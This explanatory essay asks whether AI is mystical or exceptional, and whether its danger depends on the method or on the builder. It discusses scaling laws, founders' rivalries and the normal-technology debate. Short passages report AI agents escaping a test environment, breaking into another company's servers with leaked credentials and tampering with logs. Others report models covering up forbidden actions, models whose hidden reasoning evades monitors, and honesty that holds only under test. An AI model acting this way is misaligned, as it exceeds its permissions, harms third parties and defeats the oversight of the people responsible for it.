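# Is advanced AI mystical or exceptional, and does its danger depend on who builds it?

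## The question, the technology and the companies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. A handful of companies are trying to build one, and some of their founders have warned that it could end in catastrophe. People who argue about that danger keep returning to two questions. The first is whether building advanced AI is mystical, or at least so exceptional that the usual ways of handling a risky technology would fail. The second is whether the danger depends on who builds it.

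The method view is that the danger comes from how advanced AI is made, which is by training very large neural networks with ever more computing power. On this view, a cautious company faces much the same danger as a reckless one. The builder view is that the danger depends greatly on which organisation builds and runs the system, because organisations differ in competence, caution and security. Other people think most of the risk comes from how AI is used once it exists.

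The two questions are related. If AGI needed a rare insight that only one team possessed, the danger would depend heavily on that team's character. If it needs a widely known recipe and a lot of money, any rich organisation can make it, and one company's restraint does less to reduce the danger. The builder can still matter, since two chemical plants can run the same process and have very different accident records. It therefore helps to know how advanced AI is built.

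### Pretraining and the scaling law

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the various techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler and less interpretable process: training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki thinks it is wrong to picture modern AI as ordinary software with a separate technique behind each ability, though it can look that way from a distance.

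That process is pretraining, and every frontier developer (an organisation training AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) begins with it. The models train mostly on text from the internet. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) put the amount behind leading models at around 15 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in twenty gives 3.0. The program calculates how a slight change to each parameter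 would alter the penalty, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next batch of text. Nobody programs grammar or chemistry into the network, and any it learns, it learns because that improved its predictions.

The average penalty on text outside the training set is the model's loss. It falls as developers spend more training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations or FLOP. It falls so regularly that researchers can fit a formula to it, a scaling law. In the form that Zhao (2026) gives in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the formula is

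L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much compute. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since no predictor can know for certain which word a novelist will choose. A is a positive constant that sets the size of the avoidable error, and the exponent α sets how fast that error shrinks as C grows. Zhao treats the formula as a local empirical fit, not a universal theorem. The constants apply to one training recipe, over the range of sizes people have tried.

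In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use a version of this formula with a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of 1/6.5, or about 0.154, which makes A roughly 1,086. For a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the avoidable part of the loss is 0.22 and the total loss is 1.91. With ten times the compute, the avoidable part is 0.15 and the total is 1.84. Each further tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable part, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

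Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, use the standard rule of thumb that compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and that a developer does best with about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a tenfold increase in compute means going from a model of about 90 billion parameters trained on 1.8 trillion tokens to one of 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises only from 14.8% to 15.8%. At the floor, it would be 18.5%.

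This looks like a terrible bargain. Developers keep paying because small drops in loss have come with large gains in ability. On a test set of OpenAI's own code, Pachocki reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and wrote that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. (Those figures come from different text, so they don't compare with the 1.84 above.)

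*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose first author was the physicist Jared Kaplan, used an earlier version of the formula with no floor and an exponent of about 0.054. The gap between 0.054 and 0.154 is less of a disagreement than it looks, because a curve that has to approach zero must fall more slowly to match the same data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a scaling law with a floor to smaller models, trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, the company used that law to predict the model's final loss very accurately. Particular skills were harder to forecast. OpenAI did predict the pass rate on a set of programming problems, but on one reasoning task, where earlier models had done worse as they got larger, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

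The formula has no term for the company, which supports the method view fairly well, but A and α depend on the recipe, and recipes differ. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a lenient loss target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, so the better design saved more compute at larger scale. Most changes to the transformer since 2017 had much smaller effects. Ferbach and colleagues improved compute efficiency by up to 40% with a better rule for adjusting the parameters. That is a useful advantage for whoever has it, but they published the rule and its code. A regression study has since tried to measure how much of the difference between finished models comes from compute and how much from the firm.

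### Post-training and agents

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. If asked a question, it may well reply with four more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training is the further training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. In another, the model makes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Both are kinds of reinforcement learning. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

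The developer's choices are clearest here. People at the company decide what to reward, what the model should refuse, and how hard to look for behaviour that scores well for the wrong reasons.

Post-training added more to models' abilities in 2025 than it had in 2023. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in compute to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training a smaller model. Developers had also turned to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and so use more computing power for each answer. Caputo thought in 2025 that a lack of good data might be limiting further gains from pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz examined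 OpenAI's loss figures and found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. He concluded that the company's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

Progress in pretraining then sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from the same figures that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that the test set is small. Even allowing generously for that, the wall of 2025 now looks like a pause, and Raschka (2026) says as much in the title of *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

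The last step is putting the model to work. On its own, a model only produces text. A developer or customer can turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that supplies a task and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. This may repeat hundreds of times without a person looking. An agent with the right passwords can delete a database by mistake, which is more serious than a chatbot writing a bad paragraph. Whoever runs the agent chooses its permissions and decides whether anyone reads the logs, so two organisations can run the same model at quite different levels of risk.

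### Four kinds of danger

"Dangerous" covers several different things in this debate, and the builder may matter for one and hardly at all for another.

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend. The method view applies most naturally to this danger. Training rewards what a model does, and more than one set of aims can produce the rewarded behaviour, so good intentions at the company don't guarantee good aims in the model. A careful developer might still test for longer, notice the problem and hold the model back. Much of the dispute is about whether it would notice.

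Misuse means a person deliberately using a working model to cause harm. According to Caputo, the harms that regulators worry about most include chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks and mass disinformation, as well as loss of control of the AI itself. A company that serves its model over the internet can filter requests and close accounts. A company that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives up most of that control on release, however responsible the company is. How a company releases its model can therefore affect the risk of misuse more than the company's general character does.

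Accidents or theft at the developer include an agent breaking out of a test environment or a spy copying the model's parameters. Of all the dangers, this one depends most on who builds the model. It is also the closest to ordinary industrial safety, since some organisations take precautions and others don't. But once someone steals the parameters, the builder's restrictions on who may use the model no longer have any effect.

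Concentration of power differs from the other risks because it doesn't require a malfunction. The AI does exactly what its few owners want. Progress on misalignment doesn't help with this and could make it worse, since an obedient system is more useful to a would-be tyrant. It seems obvious that this danger depends greatly on who builds the AI. One can also hold that nobody should have such power, in which case giving it to someone else is a poor remedy.

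### Where the companies came from

Several of the companies began out of fear that the wrong people would hold that power. DeepMind, a research company whose stated aim was to build general AI, started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Tom's Hardware lists DeepMind's success among the likely reasons OpenAI exists, and the founders' emails support this. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails released largely through Musk's later lawsuit. OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit, and a draft of its announcement promised to keep the power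 of digital intelligence from becoming "overly concentrated". Two months later Musk told a colleague that DeepMind was causing "extreme mental stress", and blamed its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

In April 2026, Musk testified that OpenAI originated in a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", roughly someone who unfairly favours humans over machines (Fortune, 2026). He was suing OpenAI at the time for betraying its mission. The emails support the same conclusion and are better evidence because they were written before the falling-out.

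They also contain an early version of the present argument. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote that if AI capability jumped suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AGI came closer. That March Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped instead that if there were many AI agents of about equal ability, the rest could keep any bad one in check. Sutskever also wrote that powerful ideas come from top people and that massive computer clusters "play a less important role". If so, hiring the right researchers would largely determine who built AGI first, but the scaling laws of 2020 made that harder to believe.

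The distrust soon spread within OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes a rivalry between Musk and Altman, dating from about 2017, over who should run OpenAI and prevent an AI "dictatorship". Musk left the board in 2018. In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with a group of colleagues who had also left, including Daniela Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who had worked on the scaling-law paper. Their premise was that a company more focused on safety should be at the frontier. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and presented it as a truth-seeking alternative to existing labs. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had a safe superintelligent system, so that commercial pressure would not set its pace.

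These founders all acted on the builder view, but that is weak evidence for it, because people who start companies tend to think well of their own judgement. Distrust of one developer repeatedly led people to start another, and at least OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI went on to train large networks in the way described above.

As of December 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini. Observers disagree about which companies belong in the top group. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) describes the frontier as a race between those two companies and rates their models equal in quality. *四位掌权者，四种命运* (TMTPost, 2026), a Chinese trade-press survey from August, counts four American giants. The fourth is Musk's company, which has merged with SpaceX and is now called SpaceXAI.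 Neither list includes Safe Superintelligence. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which release many of their models with open weights.

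## Is there anything mystical about how AI is made?

Calling AI mystical can mean that its makers talk about it in religious terms, that nobody fully understands a trained model, or that something beyond ordinary computation happens inside one. There is good evidence for the religious talk and for the gaps in understanding, but none for anything beyond computation. These claims are easy to confuse because the same word covers all three. An executive's religious language isn't evidence that the product is weak, and gaps in the theory of neural networks aren't evidence that they are supernatural.

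### Religious talk about AGI

The best-known example comes from OpenAI, where Sutskever, then chief scientist, reportedly led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings, according to Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review (October 2025). Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* cites the chants as an example of the mysticism around the term. In 2023 Sutskever told colleagues that OpenAI would build a bunker before it released AGI, and that entering it would be optional. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) takes this account from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with some 90 current and former employees. A researcher who heard the remark told Hao that Sutskever and some others believed AGI would bring about "a rapture".

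The bunker is a strange idea, but Sutskever had a practical reason for it: he expected governments to want AGI so badly that the people who had made it would need protection. "Rapture" is an unnamed colleague's description of what other people believed. So some people at one company shared a religious mood, but it's hard to tell from this how far it spread.

Heaven compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He argues that both can survive failed predictions, promise a better future to people who see a hidden truth, and offer salvation from the world. When GPT-5 disappointed many of its admirers in the summer of 2025, they predicted a later date for AGI and went on believing in it. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, told Heaven about an Arizona group whose members thought they were immortal. Whenever one of them died, the others decided that the person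 must have done something wrong. When Heaven suggested that belief in AGI was a matter of faith, David Krueger, an AI researcher who expected AGI in about five years, replied that the real matter of faith was the belief that it won't come.

A year later, Krueger's side of that exchange holds up rather well. The disappointment with GPT-5 was followed by faster pretraining gains in 2026 and the mathematical results that Pachocki described, so the people who kept believing have so far read the evidence correctly. Heaven is more convincing about how vague the goal is, and predictions of AGI are difficult to refute without an agreed definition of it. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI for a colleague's book in the 2000s and later co-founded DeepMind, has said he had no especially clear definition in mind.

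Other critics see the mystical talk about AI as a sales pitch. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that the mythology of AGI keeps investment flowing and has become "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate harm of data centres by arguing that people won't coordinate to stop climate change and AGI has the best chance of solving it. The institute also points to an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI in financial terms, as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

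O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025, calls the prophecy of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe make themselves look like the only suitable guardians, which brings them capital and keeps regulation light. His best evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees who had joined to save humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the motive was profit all along. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* describes Altman's opponents as more cautious believers, worried about trying "to create God in a box". Both readings could be right, since OpenAI employed both sincere believers and people who wanted the money.

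Commercial motives explain the spread of the idea much better than its origin. In 1951, when nobody had an AI product to sell, Alan Turing told radio listeners that they should expect machines to take control at some stage. Legg recalled that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put you on the "lunatic fringe". A company can also profit from a true claim. The AI Now Institute offers more direct evidence, a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, but progress in 2026 has made that survey much less persuasive.

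Opponents of regulation have a creed too. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared the manifesto of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with the research philosophy of an institute concerned with present harms and a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments intervene. They found that each kind of story narrows the policies its believers consider, so that people who fear extinction want central control and people who expect abundance want no regulation. Andreessen has called AI safety critics "a cult", as Hays (2024) reports in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*. His own manifesto has sentences that begin "We believe", in which he states that more technology can solve every material problem.

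Religious language can also mislead people who write laws. Shortly after President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence", Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) called for regulators to drop the mythology. Sinha objects, for example, to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations". The word wrongly suggests a lapse from normal perception, because a model does the same kind of calculation whether its answer is true or false. Regulators should therefore expect errors from a system that is working as designed.

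Sinha makes the same complaint about phrases such as "rogue agency". Reporters used such phrases when OpenAI's test agents got out of their test environment, used leaked credentials to enter servers at the software company Hugging Face, and tampered with logs. Changing the words helps less here, because the software still got into another company's servers.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport blamed that incident on belief. He argued that OpenAI ran reckless experiments because its people saw a hacking test as a step towards "summoning a digital God". This is a version of the builder view, since it implies that a company using the same technique to make dull, useful products would cause much less harm. Newport admits that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public may have added pressure,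 and a firm with no religious feeling could cut the same corners to impress investors. Much of his evidence also comes from private conversations with people connected to the companies.

### Magic as an excuse

*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) makes a more careful case against describing AI as magic. The title is their name for presenting deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, both as magic that science can't yet explain and as a reliable guide to who people really are. They start from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought modern societies had replaced magic with the confidence that people can, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning is calculation, yet even its experts can't fully explain why it works. Campolo and Crawford noticed that talk of magic appears when the systems succeed, whereas ordinary hype covers up a technology's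 failures.

When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its moves left him "speechless", and a reporter wrote of moments of genius. Campolo and Crawford reply that the program was doing mathematical optimisation on a huge scale. That's true, but in trying to demystify AlphaGo they wrongly describe it as analysing every possible move, which no computer could do because Go has far too many positions. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out the few moves worth examining.

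Campolo and Crawford's more troubling example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used a neural network and a simple statistical model to guess sexual orientation from dating-site photographs of white people. The system was right for 81% of the men and 71% of the women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski suggested that faces hold more information about orientation than the human brain can perceive, and speculated about hormones before birth. Campolo and Crawford object that the study substituted a high score for an explanation. Dating photographs also show grooming, glasses and camera angles, so the score alone can't establish which features the system used.

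Campolo and Crawford object that this way of talking relieves makers of responsibility, because they can always ask "how could we have known?" They are convincing that makers can use this excuse, but that doesn't mean anyone should accept it. Ignorance about a product is normally a reason to test it more. Drug companies, for example, sell some medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, and regulators respond by requiring trials before sale.

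A company could make the same excuse without claiming that AI is mystical. After an accident, it could argue that the danger comes from the method, so any competitor would have had the same accident. The danger might well come from the method, but the company would still have chosen to use it.

### What nobody understands about a trained model

People have compared AI to alchemy since at least 1961, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus used the comparison to criticize overconfident researchers. Hubert Dreyfus later wrote that early success had always let alchemists justify carrying on. By 2017 the complaint had changed, because neural networks plainly did work. That December, Google researcher Ali Rahimi said in an award speech at the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy, because practitioners often couldn't explain why one model trained well and another failed. Yann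 LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that engineers often build things before anyone has the theory, and that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He was right about the history, but many steam boilers exploded before the theory was developed.

A developer can look up every parameter in a model and repeat every multiplication. But nobody has a useful description that explains how those billions of numbers produce a particular answer and predicts what the model will do with a request unlike any in its training. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its research on the subject, says of such models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

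This is compatible with the scaling law that let OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss accurately. The law forecasts an average over a huge amount of text, and an average can change smoothly even when its parts do not. In the same way, an insurer can predict next year's total claims fairly well without knowing which houses will burn down.

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on adding three-digit numbers, and learning to add cuts a model's penalty on those tokens from 3.0 to 0.1. Its loss then falls by 2.9 / 10,000, or 0.00029. With the constants from Gundlach and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute from 10^24 FLOP cuts the loss by about 0.066, which is more than 200 times as much. Nobody looking at the loss curve would notice that the model had learned to add, and the same would be true if it had learned to break into computers.

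The usual way of scoring makes skills look even more sudden. Suppose a task's answer is 30 tokens long and is marked correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^30. That is about 0.1% at p = 0.80, 4% at 0.90, 21% at 0.95 and 74% at 0.99. As the model steadily improves on each token, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

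In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected skills that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked, and called them emergent. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition, while larger ones did far better. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this interpretation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, scores rose gradually with model size instead of jumping.

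Schaeffer's group made the leaps in ability much less mysterious, but this helps forecasters less than they might hope. Real tasks often give no partial credit. A password with one wrong character, for example, doesn't work. Partial credit can also reveal a developing skill only if someone thinks to test for it.

A model's motives are harder to predict than its skills because no score measures motives directly, and different aims can earn the same reward. A consistently honest model does no better on the questions a developer can check than one that tells the truth only when the situation looks like a test.

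Campolo and Crawford describe an older case in which good scores hid what a network had learned. Image-recognition networks did well on ordinary photographs, but when Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern, invisible to people, to a photograph of a panda, one network confidently labelled it a gibbon. It had learned to look for something slightly different from what people mean by a panda.

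Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model works by looking inside it. As the model runs, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers search these for patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas or steps, and they have had successes. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic's team reported geometric structure in how a model handles a counting task.

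The larger ambition was to reverse-engineer a whole model and explain how its parts produce its behaviour. Two leading teams have since made that less of a priority. Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's group had turned from this goal to "pragmatic interpretability", working directly on problems that matter for AGI going well. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). That team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

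Lindsey doesn't call full understanding impossible, and most of the reasons given for the change are about urgency. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to work out why. Reading a reasoning model's written reasoning for signs of trouble is an easier way to check it, but this is becoming less reliable. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's.

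As of December 2026, researchers can investigate particular incidents and sometimes find the cause, but they have no dependable way to determine a model's aims from its parameters. This gives the method view some support, because rival companies have the same problem and good intentions don't solve it. The builder still decides whether to pay for a team to investigate and whether to delay a release when the team finds a problem.

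### "It is just maths"

None of these gaps is a reason to think that a model does anything besides arithmetic. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A person with a pencil could work out the next token by hand and, apart from rounding, get the same result as the computer. For a model with 290 billion parameters, this would take about 580 billion steps, or about 18,000 years at one step a second.

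People therefore say of AI that "it is just maths", but they draw surprisingly different conclusions from the phrase. Andreessen, whose firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, has used it to dismiss concerns about AI and to oppose regulation. Hays quotes a March 2024 post in which Andreessen wrote that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips", and an earlier one in which he called regulating AI the foundation of "a new totalitarianism". His colleague Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, listed "attempting to regulate math" among policies that he said have failed every time.

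At a conference in November 2024, Amodei answered the argument that AI is harmless because it is just maths. He joked that a brain is just maths too, since a neuron fires and sums up calculations, and that by the same reasoning nobody should have feared Hitler. "The whole universe is math," he said. The joke works against that argument, but it blurs the difference between things that mathematics can describe, such as a brain or a storm, and a model in use, which is itself a calculation.

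A computer worm is a better counterexample, because it too is only code, yet it can shut down a hospital. Casado himself mentions worms as a new threat that early internet policy had to deal with, so he can't think that being made of code puts something beyond the reach of policy. His main argument is that new rules should wait for evidence of marginal risk, meaning risk that AI adds to what existing computer systems pose. That argument is much better than the slogan, but it depends on the evidence, which has changed. In 2024 Casado could write that AI appeared "tremendously safe", but the attacks on real systems that Lindsey lists are just what he says regulators should look for.

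The claim that nobody can regulate mathematics conflates knowing how to train a model with actually training one. Anyone can learn from a textbook how to adjust parameters, and a law against knowing it would be absurd and probably useless. But training a frontier model requires buildings full of chips and enormous amounts of electricity, and governments routinely regulate buildings and electricity. Casado even grants that restrictions on chip exports have had "limited but likely positive outcomes", although Andreessen includes chips in his list of things that restricting AI would restrict. Open-weight models are harder to regulate because, like films, they are easy to copy, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

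Andreessen also said, in a December 2024 podcast interview, that he had met members of the Biden administration that spring and objected that they couldn't lock AI down because universities everywhere teach the maths. By his account, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

This story is one participant's memory of a private meeting, and he told it while campaigning against AI regulation. The precedent is real, because American law has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret since 1946. But Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and no government can make it secret again. A state could at most keep new discoveries secret, and proposals to restrict AI research would have to accept that limit. Even if the story is accurate, it shows only that some officials believed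 they had the power to try to keep AI research secret, and it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

The method view shares Andreessen's premise that AI is only mathematics but reaches the opposite conclusion about its danger. On this view, no company has a secret ingredient, and anyone who runs the procedure on enough computers gets the same kind of system with the same kind of danger. It is plausible that there is no secret ingredient, but the rest doesn't follow, just as chemical plants that use the same process don't necessarily pose the same danger. Showing that the danger is general would also require showing that ordinary training tends to give very capable models aims their developers didn't intend, and that the precautions a careful company could realistically take would fail to catch or contain the result. Both claims could be false even though every step of training is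 arithmetic.

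## Is AI an exceptional technology or a normal one?

A technology can run on plain arithmetic and still be unlike anything that came before it. People who call AI exceptional may mean that its effects are large, that they come quickly, that it can act for itself, or that it needs special legal treatment. These properties can occur separately, though people often argue as if they came together. Electricity had enormous effects, but they took decades. Nuclear weapons are subject to extraordinary laws but don't act for themselves. A guard dog does act for itself, yet it is covered by fairly ordinary laws about owners.

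The legal question has the most immediate consequences. Aalborg University tells students of AI policy that Denmark can rely more on adapting its existing rules if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional.

### The case for "normal"

The best-known case for treating AI as normal is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they think AI could be as transformative as the industrial revolution. But they dispute claims about how fast that change will come, how independently AI will act, and what laws it requires.

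"AI as Normal Technology" describes today's AI as a normal technology, predicts that it will remain one for the foreseeable future and recommends treating it as one. It argues that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough. The paper presents this as the median outcome without attaching probabilities to it, but makes some predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

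Their argument about speed divides technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and diffusion spreads those products, first to early adopters and then, more slowly, through organisations that have to rearrange their work. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives language models as an example of invention, an AI code editor as an example of innovation, and individuals making their own simple apps as an example of early adoption. Invention can move much faster than the later stages. For example, a model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

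Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is one reason for the delays, because it is hard to anticipate how a complicated model will fail. Epic, a medical-records company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not safely let a car that drove badly practise on public roads a million times.

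They separate an AI's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". A model might be able to work out how to move a billion dollars, but it can't move them without access to an account. They therefore rely more on limiting what a model can access than on giving it good aims. They favour audits before release, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system, and least privilege, the security rule that a program should get only the access its job requires.

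That is sensible engineering, but the break-in at Hugging Face makes it less comforting, because it means a capable enough agent can sometimes gain power without permission.

### A third place to look for the danger

The theory's central claim is that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*). A long chain of decisions lies between developing a better model and harming a patient, and people can intervene at any of them.

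Narayanan and Kapoor's answer differs from both the method view and the builder view. They argue that most of the danger comes from the hospitals, banks and police forces that use AI, and from the rules and incentives around them. The sepsis tool, for example, became dangerous only when hospitals relied on it.

In a passage from "AI as Normal Technology" that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They expect market forces to provide enough incentive in many cases, with safety regulation filling the gaps. They doubt that developers can do much to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster. Email filters, browsers and staff training have a better chance of stopping the fraud, because more of the attack is visible by then.

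Development and deployment are not clearly separate inside an AI company. The Hugging Face incident happened during a test, before any customer had the system. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running an agent with tools is already a kind of deployment. That seems right, but it makes the developer the first deployer, so the developer's caution still matters a good deal.

### Does AI need extraordinary laws?

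In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was normal. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs, since American unemployment was below 5% and growth was average. He disagreed with them about danger, because AI develops abilities that even its makers don't foresee. He thought this justified extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

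Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, gives the clearest account of what legal exceptionalism would involve. An intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, if it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. They regard American controls on chip exports as modest. A presidential order that used emergency powers to require a licence for every new model would rank high on all three criteria.

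They mainly argue against nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous technology in few hands. It worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. The techniques are well known and open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so a government trying to stop the spread would have to keep adding restrictions. They cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

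They overstate the lack of a bottleneck, since the chips needed to train a frontier model are physical and scarce. Their argument is much stronger for open-weight models that have already been trained.

Kapoor and Narayanan instead want resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Austin ML Journal Club (2025) lists the four kinds in the original essay: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and political capacity for defence, taking steps that help however AI turns out, and taking steps that make sense only if AI stays under human control. In practice, this means, for example, checking orders for synthetic DNA and paying people to find flaws in hospital software. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they helped defenders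 more than attackers.

Kapoor and Narayanan make two admissions that weaken their case for resilience over restriction. They accept that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, so slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse. They also accept that the American government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience needs. If hospitals need years to fix their systems and attackers need months to get a capable model, a few months' delay is worth having. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that restricting access might help in the short run, which makes the two policies look more complementary than opposed, since restriction would give people more time to build resilience.

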